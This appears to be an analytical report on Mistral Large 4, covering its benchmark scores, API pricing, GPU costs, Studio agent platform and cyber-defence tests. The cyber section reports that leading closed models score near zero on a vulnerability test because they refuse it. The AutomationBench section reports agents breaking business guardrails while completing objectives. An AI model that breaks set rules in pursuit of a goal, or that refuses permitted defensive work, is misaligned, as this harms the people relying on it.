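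| Assumption | Score after three more weeks |
| --- | --- |
| Gains are levelling off towards a limit of 45% | 44% |
| The model gains the same number of points each time | 54% |
| The score grows by the same percentage each time | 59% |

A third measurement would help tell these apart. Mistral probably has many, since developers usually test a model repeatedly during training, so its statement may rest on good internal evidence. It would need to publish those results and the amount of computing used for each, because if it used more chips in the last week than in the first, steady progress per day could hide shrinking progress per unit of computing.

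There are still good reasons to expect further gains. There is plenty of room for higher scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% in Artificial Analysis's run for the Intelligence Index. Compute is also unlikely to be the limit, since three weeks of reinforcement learning would take about 1% of the operations estimated for pretraining.

Gains can also speed up for a while as a model improves. If it passes a hard task 5% of the time, all eight attempts will fail in 66% of cases, and it will learn nothing from them. At a 20% pass rate, that happens in only 17% of cases. When the model passes nearly every attempt, it again learns little, and Mistral has to find harder tasks with reliable checks.

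The other before-and-after results give less support for a general acceleration. The Intelligence Index rose by one point, and the Cyber Index rose from 50% to 51%. Mistral's claim is plausible for terminal work, where the measured gain was large, but the published scores don't show that the gains were speeding up.

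## What does it cost to use, and how many tokens does it need?

Through Mistral's API, Large 4 costs $0.70 per million input tokens, $0.07 per million cached input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens. That is about half the full price Mistral listed at the preview. The cost of a job also depends on how many tokens the model uses, and the final release seems to need considerably fewer than the preview did.

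### Why the token price isn't the price of a job

The cost of a task is the sum of three products:

cost = new input × input price + cached input × cached price + output × output price

Output tokens cost more than input tokens because the model writes one token at a time but can process many prompt tokens at once. Reasoning text normally counts as output too, even if the user never sees it.

A model with cheaper tokens can therefore cost more per task. In August, Mistral's *Pricing* listed Mistral Medium 3.5, an older model, at $1.50 for input and $7.50 for output, more than twice what Large 4 costs now. But Artificial Analysis puts the average cost of a task in its Intelligence Index at $1.04 for Medium 3.5 and $2.06 for Large 4 on its high setting. Large 4 uses far more tokens, but it also gets far better results.

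Cached input matters most for agents, which usually resend the whole conversation with every request. If the first request has 20,000 tokens and each later one adds 2,000, the agent has sent 3.45 million input tokens after 50 requests, but only 118,000 of them were new. Mistral charges a tenth of the normal price for tokens the server reuses from its context cache, so caching the repeated part can cut the input cost from $2.42 to about $0.32.

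The discount generally applies only if the new request starts with exactly the same text as an earlier one, so a developer who puts the current time at the top of every prompt can lose the discount entirely.

### Was the October price a promotion?

On 6 October, Mistral's documentation showed two sets of prices, with the higher set crossed out. It gave no reason or end date for the cut.

| Price per million tokens | Input | Cached input | Output |
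| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preview, crossed out | $1.36 | $0.14 | $4.18 |
| Preview, after the cut | $0.68 | $0.07 | $2.09 |
| Early December | $0.70 | $0.07 | $2.10 |

Reports from that week differ on what customers paid. The French news site Actu Alt Plus, in *Mistral Large 4* (2026), gave an output price of $4.18 on 7 October and calculated that Large 4 was 4.8 times cheaper than Claude Opus 5.5. The price tracker ModelIndex.ai, in *Mistral Large 4 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), listed $2.09 on the same day. The lower figure is almost certainly right, since it matches the reduced price in the documentation. At that price, Large 4 was 9.6 times cheaper than Opus 5.5 on output.

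The price cut looks lasting, though Mistral could still raise the price later. Maier gave $0.70 and $2.10 on 9 November, and Mistral's documentation still showed those prices in early December, with no crossed-out prices. By then Mistral had moved the model from public preview to general availability. A preview promotion would probably have ended then, but the price rose by only two cents for input and one cent for output.

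Mistral may never have charged anyone the crossed-out prices. They were just below the $1.40 for input and $4.40 for output that it charged in August for GLM 5.2, a Chinese model it also hosts. The current price per token is 40% higher than that of Large 3, Mistral's previous flagship.

### What does one agent task cost?

The table compares the cost of a coding task on Large 4, on GLM 5.2 at Mistral's August price, and on Claude Opus 5.5, for which Actu Alt Plus gives prices of $4 for input and $20 for output. The task uses 4 million cached input tokens, 500,000 new input tokens and 50,000 output tokens. The Claude row assumes that Anthropic charges a tenth of the input price for cached tokens.

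| Price used | Cached input | New input | Output | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large 4, crossed-out price | $0.56 | $0.68 | $0.21 | $1.45 |
| Large 4, preview after the cut | $0.28 | $0.34 | $0.10 | $0.72 |
| Large 4, current | $0.28 | $0.35 | $0.11 | $0.74 |
| GLM 5.2, hosted by Mistral | $0.56 | $0.70 | $0.22 | $1.48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $1.60 | $2.00 | $1.00 | $4.60 |

At current prices, output makes up about 14% of the cost of this task. Without caching, the same task on Large 4 would cost $3.26.

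Large 4 isn't the cheapest open model. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, reported in August that DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.14 for input and $0.27 for output. At those prices the task would cost at most $0.64, even with no discount for cached tokens. DeepSeek has since replaced that version with V4.1 Flash, which may have a different price.

These totals assume that every model uses the same number of tokens, which is unrealistic. A model that takes twice as many steps could cost twice as much at the same price per token. Failed attempts also cost money, so if a model succeeds half the time and the customer can tell when it has failed, a successful result costs on average twice as much as a single attempt.

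Mistral takes 50% off the standard price for batch processing, in which the customer submits many requests together and waits for the results. This suits jobs such as sorting an archive. For 100,000 documents of 3,000 tokens each, with 200-token answers, the discount would cut the bill from $252 to $126. An agent can rarely use batches because each request depends on the result of the last one.

In August, Mistral also offered an enterprise service with regional data controls and premium support for 75% above the list price on some APIs. If that surcharge applies to Large 4, the agent task would cost $1.29. Built-in tools cost extra. Web searches were $30 per thousand, so 25 searches would cost $0.75, slightly more than the task's tokens at list price.

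### Low, medium and high

Large 4 has three reasoning modes. Mistral recommends high, the default, for the hardest tasks and medium for everyday ones. Low is for simple tasks and replaces an earlier mode called "None". Stanciuc reported that Mistral added low and medium because early testers, described only as governments and enterprises, wanted more control over how long the model reasons.

Artificial Analysis has tested two of the modes in the final release:

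| | Intelligence Index | Cost per task | Time per task | Wait before the answer starts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preview | 25 | $4.21 | 24.9 minutes | 53 seconds |
| Final release, high | 26 | $2.06 | 15.0 minutes | 47 seconds |
| Final release, medium | 23 | $1.41 | 11.3 minutes | 30 seconds |

Medium costs 32% less than high and scores three points lower. A company that runs 10,000 such tasks a month would save $6,500 by using medium. High is still the better choice if a mistake takes up even a few minutes of an employee's time, since the difference is only 65 cents per task.

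Neither mode is well suited to live chat, because the user waits at least half a minute for the answer to begin. Large 3, which doesn't reason first, starts after about three seconds. Low mode should be faster than medium, but Mistral's short description doesn't rule out some reasoning, which would add time and output tokens. Developers who used "None" for immediate answers may want to test low mode before they switch.

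### Three efficiency figures

The efficiency figures for Large 4 use different baselines and count different things:

| Figure | Compared with | Measured on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 47% fewer tokens per task | GLM-5.3 | Coding Agent Index |
| 30% fewer output tokens | The preview | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| High mode 50% more efficient | Presumably the preview's high mode | Not specified |

The 47% figure covers far more than the text the model writes. The scale on Mistral's chart of tokens per task goes up to 20 million, so most of the tokens must be input that the agents sent repeatedly. The saving in money could therefore be well under 47%. If Large 4 needs 4.55 million tokens for the task above, GLM-5.3 would need about 8.6 million. At Large 4's prices, those 8.6 million tokens would cost $1.39 if the mix of token types stayed the same, but only $1.02 if all the extra tokens were cached input.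 Large 4's lower token use would save 47% in the first case and 28% in the second. These percentages exclude any difference in price between the two models.

The 30% figure, by contrast, covers only output. Cutting output by 30% would directly save just three cents on the example task. The indirect saving can be larger, because the agent resends everything the model writes with each later request as part of the conversation.

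Terminal-Bench scores also rose from 28% to 41% while output fell, so output per successful attempt dropped by about 52%. That drop is a better measure of the improvement than the change in score or output alone.

Stanciuc's figure of 50% is the hardest to interpret. A mode that is "50% more efficient" might use half as many tokens, which would be close to the fall in cost that Artificial Analysis found. Or it might do one and a half times as much work with the same number of tokens, which would mean a third fewer tokens per task, close to the 30% reduction on Terminal-Bench.

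### Is it still expensive to run?

On the day of the preview, LeMagIT's *Open weight* (2026) called the cost of running the model its biggest flaw. Artificial Analysis's figure of $4.21 per task supports that criticism, especially given the model's low token prices.

The final release costs 51% less per task than the preview's $4.21, but how much of that saving comes from using fewer tokens depends on which preview price was used to calculate the $4.21. If it was the reduced price, the saving comes mostly from using fewer tokens, because the price per token has hardly changed since. If it was the crossed-out price, customers would have paid about $2.10 per task for the preview, and the final release would save them almost nothing.

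The time per task gives some support to the first explanation. Artificial Analysis calculates it by dividing the number of output tokens by the service's output speed. The time fell by 40% between the preview and the final release, so the model probably writes less. Faster servers could explain part of the drop, though. The final release's medium mode took 14.8 minutes per task in an earlier set of Artificial Analysis results and takes 11.3 now, although the model is the same.

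Together with Mistral's Terminal-Bench figure, this makes it fairly certain that the model uses far fewer output tokens. The cut in total cost is less certain because much of an agent's bill is for input tokens.

### When would rented GPUs be cheaper?

Mistral's compressed version of Large 4 can run on four B200 GPUs. Renting them costs the same whether they are busy or idle, so the question is how many tokens they must process each hour to beat the API:

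break-even in millions of tokens per hour = 4 × rent per GPU-hour ÷ API price per million tokens

In late 2025, specialist cloud companies charged roughly $5 per hour to rent a B200, and the largest clouds charged up to about three times as much. Digital Matters' break-even rate of 17,000 output tokens per second for an eight-GPU server implies about $16 per GPU-hour, if it counts only output at $2.10 per million tokens. The table uses $5, $16 and a rate in between. Anyone with a current quote can scale the results in proportion.

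| Rent per GPU-hour | Four GPUs, per hour | Output tokens only | Artificial Analysis's mix | The agent task above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 | $20 | 9.5 million | 50 million | 124 million, or 27 tasks |
| $10 | $40 | 19 million | 100 million | 248 million, or 54 tasks |
| $16 | $64 | 30 million | 160 million | 396 million, or 87 tasks |

Large 4 costs $0.40 per million tokens on Artificial Analysis's mix of 70% cached input, 20% new input and 10% output. The agent task averages only $0.16 per million because 88% of its tokens are cached, so the GPUs have to process many more tokens to save the same amount.

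Four B200s might manage 27 agent tasks an hour. At 50 tokens per second per agent, the 50,000 output tokens of one task would take about 17 minutes, so around eight agents would have to run at once. With 100,000 tokens of context each, their caches would need about 50 GB by the earlier estimate for Large 4, which fits in the roughly 110 GB left on the four cards after loading the weights. At $16 per GPU-hour, the operator would need 24 agents running at once, and their 150 GB of caches wouldn't fit. Time spent waiting for tests to run would further raise the number of agents needed.

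These figures also assume that the GPUs are busy day and night. imec's *How many devs*, a guide from a Belgian research centre, explains that an operator has to pay around the clock for enough capacity to handle the busiest moment. If a company's developers use the model for 40 hours a week, the four GPUs would have to complete about 114 tasks an hour during that time to break even at the $5 rent, which is very unlikely. The company could return the GPUs every evening, if its provider allows it and has some available the next morning.

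Four GPUs at $5 an hour each cost about $14,600 a month, which would pay for nearly 20,000 of these tasks through the API. Running the model on them breaks even at 27 tasks an hour, or 41 if maintaining the server also takes $7,300 worth of an engineer's time each month.

Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, reached a similar conclusion for two smaller Mistral models, Large 3 and Small 4. It put the break-even point at 350 million to 1.6 billion tokens a day and found that a single cluster couldn't process that many. This finding carries some weight because Spheron would benefit commercially from the opposite answer. IntuitionLabs (2026) argues that no single break-even point applies to everyone, because it depends on things like request volume, GPU utilization and staff costs.

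For most companies, the API will be much cheaper than renting four B200s. Renting could save money for a company that gets a low rate and has enough work to keep the GPUs busy overnight, such as a large backlog of documents. But Mistral's batch discount would halve the API price for that kind of work, doubling the number of tokens needed to break even.

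## What can businesses do with it through Mistral Studio?

Mistral Studio is a platform for building and running agents that do company work, such as reviewing suspicious payments. Large 4 chooses the steps and writes the text, while Studio connects it to company data, manages permissions and keeps records. Mistral documents these Studio features well, but there is much less evidence on how well Large 4 does business tasks than on how well it codes.

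Mistral expanded Studio in November 2026 and marketed it as a way to put Le Chonk to work. The main addition was managed agents, which can work on a task for hours or days.

### Agents, workflows and apps

Mistral's Studio documentation describes three kinds of system. An agent chooses each step based on what it has found so far. A workflow is ordinary code that follows fixed rules, and Studio retries any step that fails. An app gives employees a screen where they can review results or approve an action.

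A bank could handle suspicious payments by combining a workflow that sorts incoming alerts, an agent that investigates each one, and an app that shows the findings to an analyst. Workflows are better wherever the rules are known in advance, because they are cheaper and more predictable. An agent suits the investigation because the most useful next step depends on the results of the previous one.

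### Following one agent through a payment alert

The example in Mistral's *Managed Agents* is a payment review agent at a bank. The sample code uses fake bank systems, but a real bank would follow much the same steps.

A developer first defines the agent in a short Python program that specifies the model, the instructions and the tools. Here the instructions might be to compare the payment with the customer's usual behaviour and write a short review. Mistral's *Version control for prompts & skills in Studio* describes a central store that keeps every version of such instructions and records who owns them. This history is useful when a bank has to explain months later why the agent acted as it did.

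Each tool is a function that the harness runs when the model requests it. The payment agent has tools to read the alert, the account history, the customer's identity file, sanctions lists and news, and another to open a case. The bank can write its own tools or use connectors, which are ready-made links to other software. Mistral had more than 60 connectors in June, according to its *Bringing more control over your connectors*. Administrators can limit a connector to one team's workspace and switch off individual tools, so an agent could read customer records but not change them.

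In the example, a customer tries to send €9,800 to a new account in the United Arab Emirates, 8.5 times their largest payment in the past year. The agent goes through the records one tool call at a time, then requests permission to open a case. The harness waits for an analyst to approve the request before opening the case, and the agent then delivers its review.

The developer decides which tool calls need approval, and either a person or a program can approve them. In this design, approval protects customers from false alarms but doesn't catch missed fraud. If the agent wrongly classifies a payment as harmless, it doesn't request a case and the analyst never sees the alert, so a bank would have to check a sample of the alerts the agent dismissed.

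An approval request expires after one hour. A session ends after four hours if the agent is only waiting for a person, and after 24 hours in any case. An alert from Friday evening would exceed all three default limits by Monday morning, so a bank without weekend staff would have to raise them.

### Logging and evaluation

The session records every message, tool call and result. If the server running a deployed agent crashes, the work continues from the last finished step. Studio also turns each round of work into a trace, which shows the model and tool calls and helps developers find where something went wrong. Mistral keeps separate audit logs of actions within an organisation, across Studio and Vibe.

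Evaluations let a developer run two versions of an agent on the same real cases before releasing the new one. Suppose a bank tests its agent on 1,000 old alerts, of which 50 turned out to be fraud (all the numbers are invented):

| | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud found, out of 50 | 42 | 47 |
| False alarms, out of 950 | 60 | 140 |
| Correct decisions overall | 93.2% | 85.7% |

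The new version catches five more frauds, but it makes more mistakes overall and gives the analysts 80 extra cases. The bank may well prefer the new version, so it should compare missed frauds and false alarms separately rather than use one accuracy score.

Only customers on Mistral's Enterprise tier get traces and evaluations in Studio. Smaller companies can deploy the same agent but would need other software to trace and evaluate it, which is a serious gap for an agent that handles money.

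### Where does the agent run?

Managed agents can run in three ways:

| Set-up | Who runs the harness | Where the session is kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development | The customer's own program | In that program's memory |
| Self-hosted deployment | The customer, on its own servers | With Mistral |
| Managed deployment | Mistral | With Mistral |

In a self-hosted setup, the bank's tools run inside its own network, but Mistral stores the results they return as part of the session. The model also normally runs on Mistral's API. Customers can put it behind their own gateway, which might let them use a copy of Large 4 on their own hardware. Mistral offers zero data retention for some API services on request, but storing a session means retaining its data, so a bank with strict rules would need to settle this with Mistral first.

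In its announcement, Mistral invites customers to deploy agents, workflows and apps in the cloud or on their own premises, but according to its documentation, apps run only in Mistral's cloud. The bank BNP Paribas reports running Studio on its own infrastructure, so large customers may get arrangements that the standard documentation leaves out.

Anyone building on managed agents now will probably also have to rewrite some code later, because the feature is in public preview and Mistral warns that updates can require changes. Mistral released its previous system for building agents, the Agents API, in May 2025 and has already moved the guides for it to the deprecated section of its documentation.

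### How do Forge and Vibe differ from Studio?

Vibe is the ready-made product for employees. It began as a coding tool and later absorbed the chat assistant Le Chat. According to Mistral's *Platform overview*, it now has a Work mode for research, documents and scheduled tasks, and a Code mode that edits software projects under the user's supervision. Employees can also use agents and workflows from Studio inside Vibe, so a company doesn't always have to build a separate app.

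Forge is for companies that want to change the model's weights through further training. Mistral introduced it in March 2026 as a system for building models "grounded in their proprietary knowledge". Studio gives a model instructions, documents and tools without changing its weights.

| | Vibe | Studio | Forge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main users | Employees | Software developers | Machine-learning teams |
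| What they get | A ready-made assistant | Custom agents, workflows and apps | A custom model |
| Changes the weights? | No | No | Yes |

For the payment agent, a bank should start with Studio. Account balances and sanctions lists change constantly, so the agent has to look them up. A model trained on last month's list would be out of date. Training becomes useful when good instructions and tools are not enough, for example if the model keeps misjudging a type of fraud that experienced analysts recognise. The bank could train it on thousands of past alerts and reward decisions that match the known outcome. Those outcomes would need to be reliable, because a model trained on analysts' past decisions would also learn their mistakes.

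Mistral trained Large 4 in the same environment, which is a good sign that the software works at scale, but customers may not see similar gains. Most companies have neither Mistral's hardware nor its large supply of tasks with automatic checks. They also have to retest a custom model, since training on one task can make it worse at others.

### Can it handle office workflows?

Mistral pitches Large 4 for financial analysis, satellite and aerial images, technical drawings and chip design, as Franzen reported at the preview. It supports its broader business claims with AutomationBench, a finance test, a legal test and an image test.

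AutomationBench comes from Zapier, a company that connects business applications, and has 657 tasks in sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) describes a version in which agents work in simulated copies of 40 applications, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. They have to work out how to use each application and deal with irrelevant or misleading records. A program then checks whether the right data ended up in the right place.

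Nearly 12,000 checks test whether the agent makes the required changes (objectives), such as updating a customer's record, and follows business rules (guardrails), such as leaving other customers' records alone. Artificial Analysis scores the share of objectives completed without breaking any guardrail. In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 73% of the objectives but scored only 48.6%, so about a third of the objectives it completed did not count.

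Closed models have improved quickly since then. In late November, Google's Gemini 4 Neon led with 79.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, and other Gemini 4 settings took the next two places. Neon completed 94% of the objectives but lost nearly 15 points for breaking rules. Small, old models such as Gemma 3 had the fewest violations, presumably because they did very little.

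In July the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 27.8%, far behind the leaders. A model could therefore be the best open one for business work and still trail closed models by a wide margin. The models tested in July also completed only about a third of the finance objectives, compared with about 60% in support and operations, which is a reason for banks to be cautious.

As with the coding tests, an AutomationBench score for Large 4 is comparable only with rivals' scores from the same version. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* uses a different scoring rule, and a combination of Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 scored only 31.4% there.

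### Finance and law

Mistral describes the preview as state of the art among open models in finance and law. For finance, it cites a test called Finance Agent, probably the one from the evaluation company Vals AI, in which agents research questions about companies using the companies' official filings. That is closer to an analyst's work than to payment review, so a good result would be little evidence of how well the bank's agent would perform.

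For law, Mistral uses the Legal Agent Benchmark from Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms. The agent reads a set of files and produces a legal document, which graders check against a list of criteria for that task. Artificial Analysis runs 120 private tasks from 24 areas of law, with three judges for each document. A document that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a serious invented claim. Vals AI runs its own modified version of the benchmark and warns that its results are not comparable with those of Artificial Analysis.

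"State of the art among open models" is also a much weaker claim than "good enough to use". A law firm needs to know how often it can use a document without correcting it, which a ranking doesn't measure. The ranking may have changed too, because Mistral made the claim about the preview and several rivals have since released new models.

### Finding objects in images

On Dense200, the preview narrowly led GPT-6 Astra, 42% to 41%. The test measures visual grounding, the ability to locate a described object in a picture, such as a particular valve in a technical drawing.

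The model typically answers with the coordinates of a box. A common way to grade the box is to compare it with one drawn by a person:

overlap score = area covered by both boxes ÷ area covered by either box

If both boxes are 100 pixels square and the model's is 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000. The overlap score is 0.67, which passes the usual threshold of 0.5. The same error lowers the score much more for small objects, to 0.2 if the boxes are 30 pixels square.

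Mistral's claim that Large 4 surpasses leading closed models at visual grounding appears to rest on this one-point lead. If the test's name means it has 200 images, and each is scored right or wrong, the lead is two images, and chance alone could easily shift either score by three or four points. The two models are best regarded as about equal. That is still impressive for an open-weight model, given how far Large 4 trails the best closed models at coding. But with a score of 42%, a company would need to check the boxes before relying on them, at least on images as crowded as the test's name suggests.

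### What do customers report?

Alongside the Studio announcement, Mistral published comments from seven customers and partners. The most concrete is from CMA CGM, a French shipping company that uses systems built with Mistral's engineers for cargo release, customer assistance and transport orders. CMA CGM says each new process is ready for production in weeks rather than months. The Spanish bank ABANCA runs Studio in its own cloud environment while Mistral runs the models, and says this lets it control how staff and systems use sensitive customer data.

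These comments show that large companies trust Studio with important work, but they are not evidence about Large 4, because none of them mentions the model and Studio can also use others. ABANCA and CMA CGM were already using Studio's workflows in April, about five months before Large 4's preview, according to Mistral's *Workflows for work that runs the business* (2026).

Mistral also chose which comments to publish, and none includes an error rate or a measured saving. Its announcement lists all seven organisations as already using Studio in production, yet the engineering company Alten writes that it "will" build agents for clients and is still training its developers. A company considering Large 4 would learn far more from a trial on a few hundred of its own past cases than from any of these comments.

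## How good is it at cyber defence, and what is Orange Cyberdefense getting?

Large 4 is one of the best open-weight models at finding and repairing flaws in source code, though two Chinese models score higher on the main index of this work. In an independent test where it had no access to source code, it came second to last. The French security company Orange Cyberdefense is getting early access to a specialised variant. It is unclear from its announcement whether this is the version with reduced moderation that Mistral promised selected partners in October.

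### Find, prove, patch

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker could exploit. A defender has to find the suspicious code, prove that the flaw is real, and then patch it without breaking the rest of the program. The proof matters because suspicious code is often harmless, for instance when an earlier check blocks the dangerous input.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests the whole job, using 920 past vulnerabilities from 139 open-source projects. All are memory-safety bugs, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't touch. Standard checking tools stop the program when this happens, so a crash serves as proof and nobody has to judge the agent's reasoning. The agent gets the project's code, typically around 600,000 lines, and the tools to build it.

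The stages are cumulative, and the results for two older closed models show where agents fail:

| Stage | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6, no spending cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finds a flaw and proves it with a crash | 67.9% | 66.3% |
| Writes a patch that stops the crash | 66.2% | 65.0% |
| The project's existing tests still pass | 65.9% | 62.6% |
| The patch also fixes the flaw on record | 22.2% | 26.2% |
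| Separate test: patches a flaw when given the proof | 87.1% | 85.8% |

Patching is the easier part. The models succeeded at it more than 85% of the time when they received the proof and the crash report, and most of their failures in the full test came before they had written a patch.

An agent passes if it reaches the third stage. It often repairs a different flaw from the one on record, since a large project usually has several, and Shi and colleagues reasonably count that as a success. A bigger weakness of the test is that it also passes a few patches that only block the crash where it appears and leave the underlying mistake in place. Shi and colleagues therefore advise developers to review an agent's patches before using them.

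### Does Large 4 lead the Cyber Index?

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched its Cyber Index in September with partners that include IBM and Nvidia. The index combines three tests:

| Test | What the model does | Tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CWE-Bench-AA | Finds a flaw in a described area of a real project and patches it | 120 private tasks across ten common categories of vulnerability |
| DeepsecBench-AA | Looks for flaws in application code | Private, scored against findings that experts verified |
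| CyberGym-E2E-AA | Finds, proves and patches a memory-safety bug | 131, one per project |

The models always get the source code and never have to build a working exploit, which is a tool that uses a flaw in an attack.

The next table gives the scores from Mistral's charts for the final release. The last column is an estimate that assumes the index is a plain average of its three tests, as Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index is.

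| Model | Cyber Index | CyberGym-E2E | Estimated average on the other two tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57% | 76% | 47.5% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 56% | 79% | 44.5% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 51% | 79% | 37% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 50% | 74% | 38% |
| Kimi K3 | 41% | Not shown | Unknown |
| GLM-5.3 | 36% | 29% | 39.5% |
| Beam 1.0 | 34% | Not shown | Unknown |

Mistral says in the summary of its release post that Large 4 "leads open-weight benchmarks in coding and defensive security", and Nolan and Stanciuc both reported a similar claim. Mistral's own chart contradicts this claim, because Large 4 is third on the Cyber Index. The six-point gap to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is probably real, since the index covers more than 250 tasks.

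Mistral was more careful in October, when it said the preview led open-weight models "developed outside China by a wide margin". That fits the chart, though Beam 1.0 is the only other open-weight model from outside China on it. Artificial Analysis's tests support the claim that the model is strong at cybersecurity, but not the claim that it leads. LeMagIT concluded more broadly that the tests support Mistral's cybersecurity claims.

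The estimates in the last column suggest that Large 4 does well mainly on CyberGym-E2E. On the other two tests, it seems to be about level with the GLM models and roughly ten points behind DeepSeek. Rounding could change each estimate by about one point. The other two tests matter more to a company that mainly writes web applications, because CyberGym-E2E covers only memory-safety bugs in C and C++, which web applications rarely use.

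### Why did one score fall from 82% to 79%?

The preview scored 82% on CyberGym-E2E, which Mistral called the highest score of any model. The final release scored 79%, level with MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Mistral says the extra training brought "massive improvements" in coding and defensive security, so a lower score is surprising. Neither Mistral's discussion of its cyber results nor Stanciuc's report explains the drop.

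Chance alone could account for the drop. With 131 tasks, 82% means 107 or 108 successes and 79% means 103 or 104, so the two versions differ by three to five tasks if each attempted every task once. Shi and colleagues found that an agent that fails a task usually fails it again, which suggests that luck decides relatively few tasks. But even if only 20 tasks had even odds of success, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 3.2 tasks, by the same calculation as for Terminal-Bench. The lead over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 76%, is just as small.

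The final release also uses fewer tokens, and less reasoning could make it fail some of the hardest tasks. Shi and colleagues found that effort matters a great deal in this test, with Claude Opus 4.5 succeeding on 19.2% of tasks with a $10 limit per task and 34.1% without a limit. A third possibility is that the final release refuses slightly more often, since Mistral strengthened its safeguards. Artificial Analysis records such refusals separately, so its data could confirm or rule this out.

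The overall Cyber Index still rose by a modest one point. If the index is a plain average, the model's scores on the other two tests improved by about three points each.

### Why do the best closed models score near zero?

Mistral says Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score close to zero on the same test because they refuse to do it. To prove a flaw is real, a model has to produce an input that triggers it. An attacker would start the same way, and the model can't easily check whether the person asking is responsible for the software.

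Lack of skill is a very unlikely explanation, because older models from the same companies did well. GPT-5.4 passed 65.9% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 62.6% when it had no spending cap. Those results cover the full set of 920 tasks and may come from different harnesses, but these differences wouldn't explain why a newer model scored almost nothing.

As on the Coding Agent Index, a refused task counts as a failure. A model that solves 90% of the tasks it accepts, but accepts only 2%, scores 1.8%, while a less skilled model that accepts every task and solves 79% scores 79%. Maier likewise calls Large 4's result partly a measure of refusal policy.

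Refusals also lower a model's score on the overall index, on which Mistral placed the preview among the top five models. If the index is a plain average, a model that scores zero on CyberGym-E2E must average 76.5% on the other two tests to match Large 4's 51%. Large 4 seems to average only about 37% on those two.

In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in cyber ability. The strongest open model it had tested, GLM-5.2 from June, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. These findings predate Large 4, but they make it unlikely that open models have suddenly overtaken closed ones.

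The ranking is still useful to a defender with an ordinary account, because a model that refuses the work is no help. It matters less to a company with special access to a restricted model. Large 4's advantage is that defenders can use it without applying for access. Boursorama's *Orange Cyberdefense annonce un partenariat avec Mistral sur la cybersécurité* (2026) reports that in April Anthropic reserved its Mythos model, which can find large numbers of vulnerabilities, for a few selected companies, and that OpenAI followed with a limited release of its own security model.

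### How much does 93% on Cybench mean?

Cybench is a set of 40 exercises from security competitions, in which the solver has to get past a protection to find a hidden piece of text. The preview solved 93% of them, which must mean 37. Mistral calls this one of the highest scores reported for an open-weight model.

Only three exercises remain unsolved, so the test can no longer separate strong models. Competitors also commonly publish their solutions afterwards, so some may be in Large 4's training text, though this may not have helped it much. Shi and colleagues found no significant difference between results on vulnerabilities disclosed before and after each model's training data ended, and they report that Cybench's developers reached a similar conclusion for their test.

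Competition exercises are also puzzles, and Sanabria (2026) points out in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that real attacks are much simpler than most of them. A high score shows that a model can work through a difficult technical problem, which is useful to a security team, but most of the team's work is quite different.

### A test without source code

Large 4's weakest result comes from BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026), a leaderboard updated on 25 November. It tests AI agents on 100 practice websites and web services with planted vulnerabilities. The agents get no source code or hints and have to work from the outside, much like penetration testers, the security experts whom companies pay to look for ways into their own systems.

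Each exercise has four steps, and the agent solves it only by proving all four. It gets a retry if the first attempt fails. The practice sites are private, so models can't have trained on them. The table shows a selection of the results:

| Model | Exercises solved, out of 100 | Steps proven, out of 400 | Cost per solved exercise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22 | 178 | $41.97 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 168 | $1.59 |
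| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 12 | 132 | $14.84 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 12 | 117 | $2.01 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 115 | $46.88 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 3 | 80 | $34.60 |

Large 4 came 19th out of 20 ranked entries. Its three solved exercises account for 12 of its 80 steps, so the other 68 must come from at least 23 exercises that it began but couldn't finish. The gap to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is far too large to be due to luck, though luck could explain part of the gap to GLM-5.3.

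Speed may have affected the results. Many of the models averaged close to 25 minutes per exercise, which suggests a time limit, and DeepSeek's model generated text almost three times as fast as Large 4. But Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about half as fast as Large 4 and solved four times as many exercises.

Refusals don't explain the result either, because BB Arena recorded none for Large 4. That supports Mistral's claim that the model does legitimate security work without unnecessary refusals, though 18 of the other 19 ranked entries also had no refusals. BB Arena left another 11 entries out of the ranking because refusals stopped each of them in more than ten exercises.

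BB Arena also sells practice sites as training material for AI models, so it gains if its exercises look difficult and useful, but that gives it no obvious reason to rank Large 4 low. The result comes from one test on one kind of target, but it makes Large 4's high scores with source code a poor guide to its ability without source code.

### What have security firms reported?

Booz Allen tested Large 4 on source code using an internal benchmark. In the release post, the firm says the model matched the "vulnerability detection recall rates" of other frontier cyber models at a compelling cost.

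The comment gives no scores, number of tasks or prices, and it doesn't name the other models. Recall is also only half of what a security team needs to know. It is the share of the real flaws that a model finds, so false alarms don't lower it. Suppose two models examine code with 50 real flaws (all the numbers are invented):

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real flaws found | 40 | 40 |
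| False alarms | 10 | 400 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Share of reports that are correct | 80% | 9% |

The models have the same recall, but Model B would waste most of the team's time. Booz Allen may well have measured false alarms too. If so, publishing the results would make its comment much more useful.

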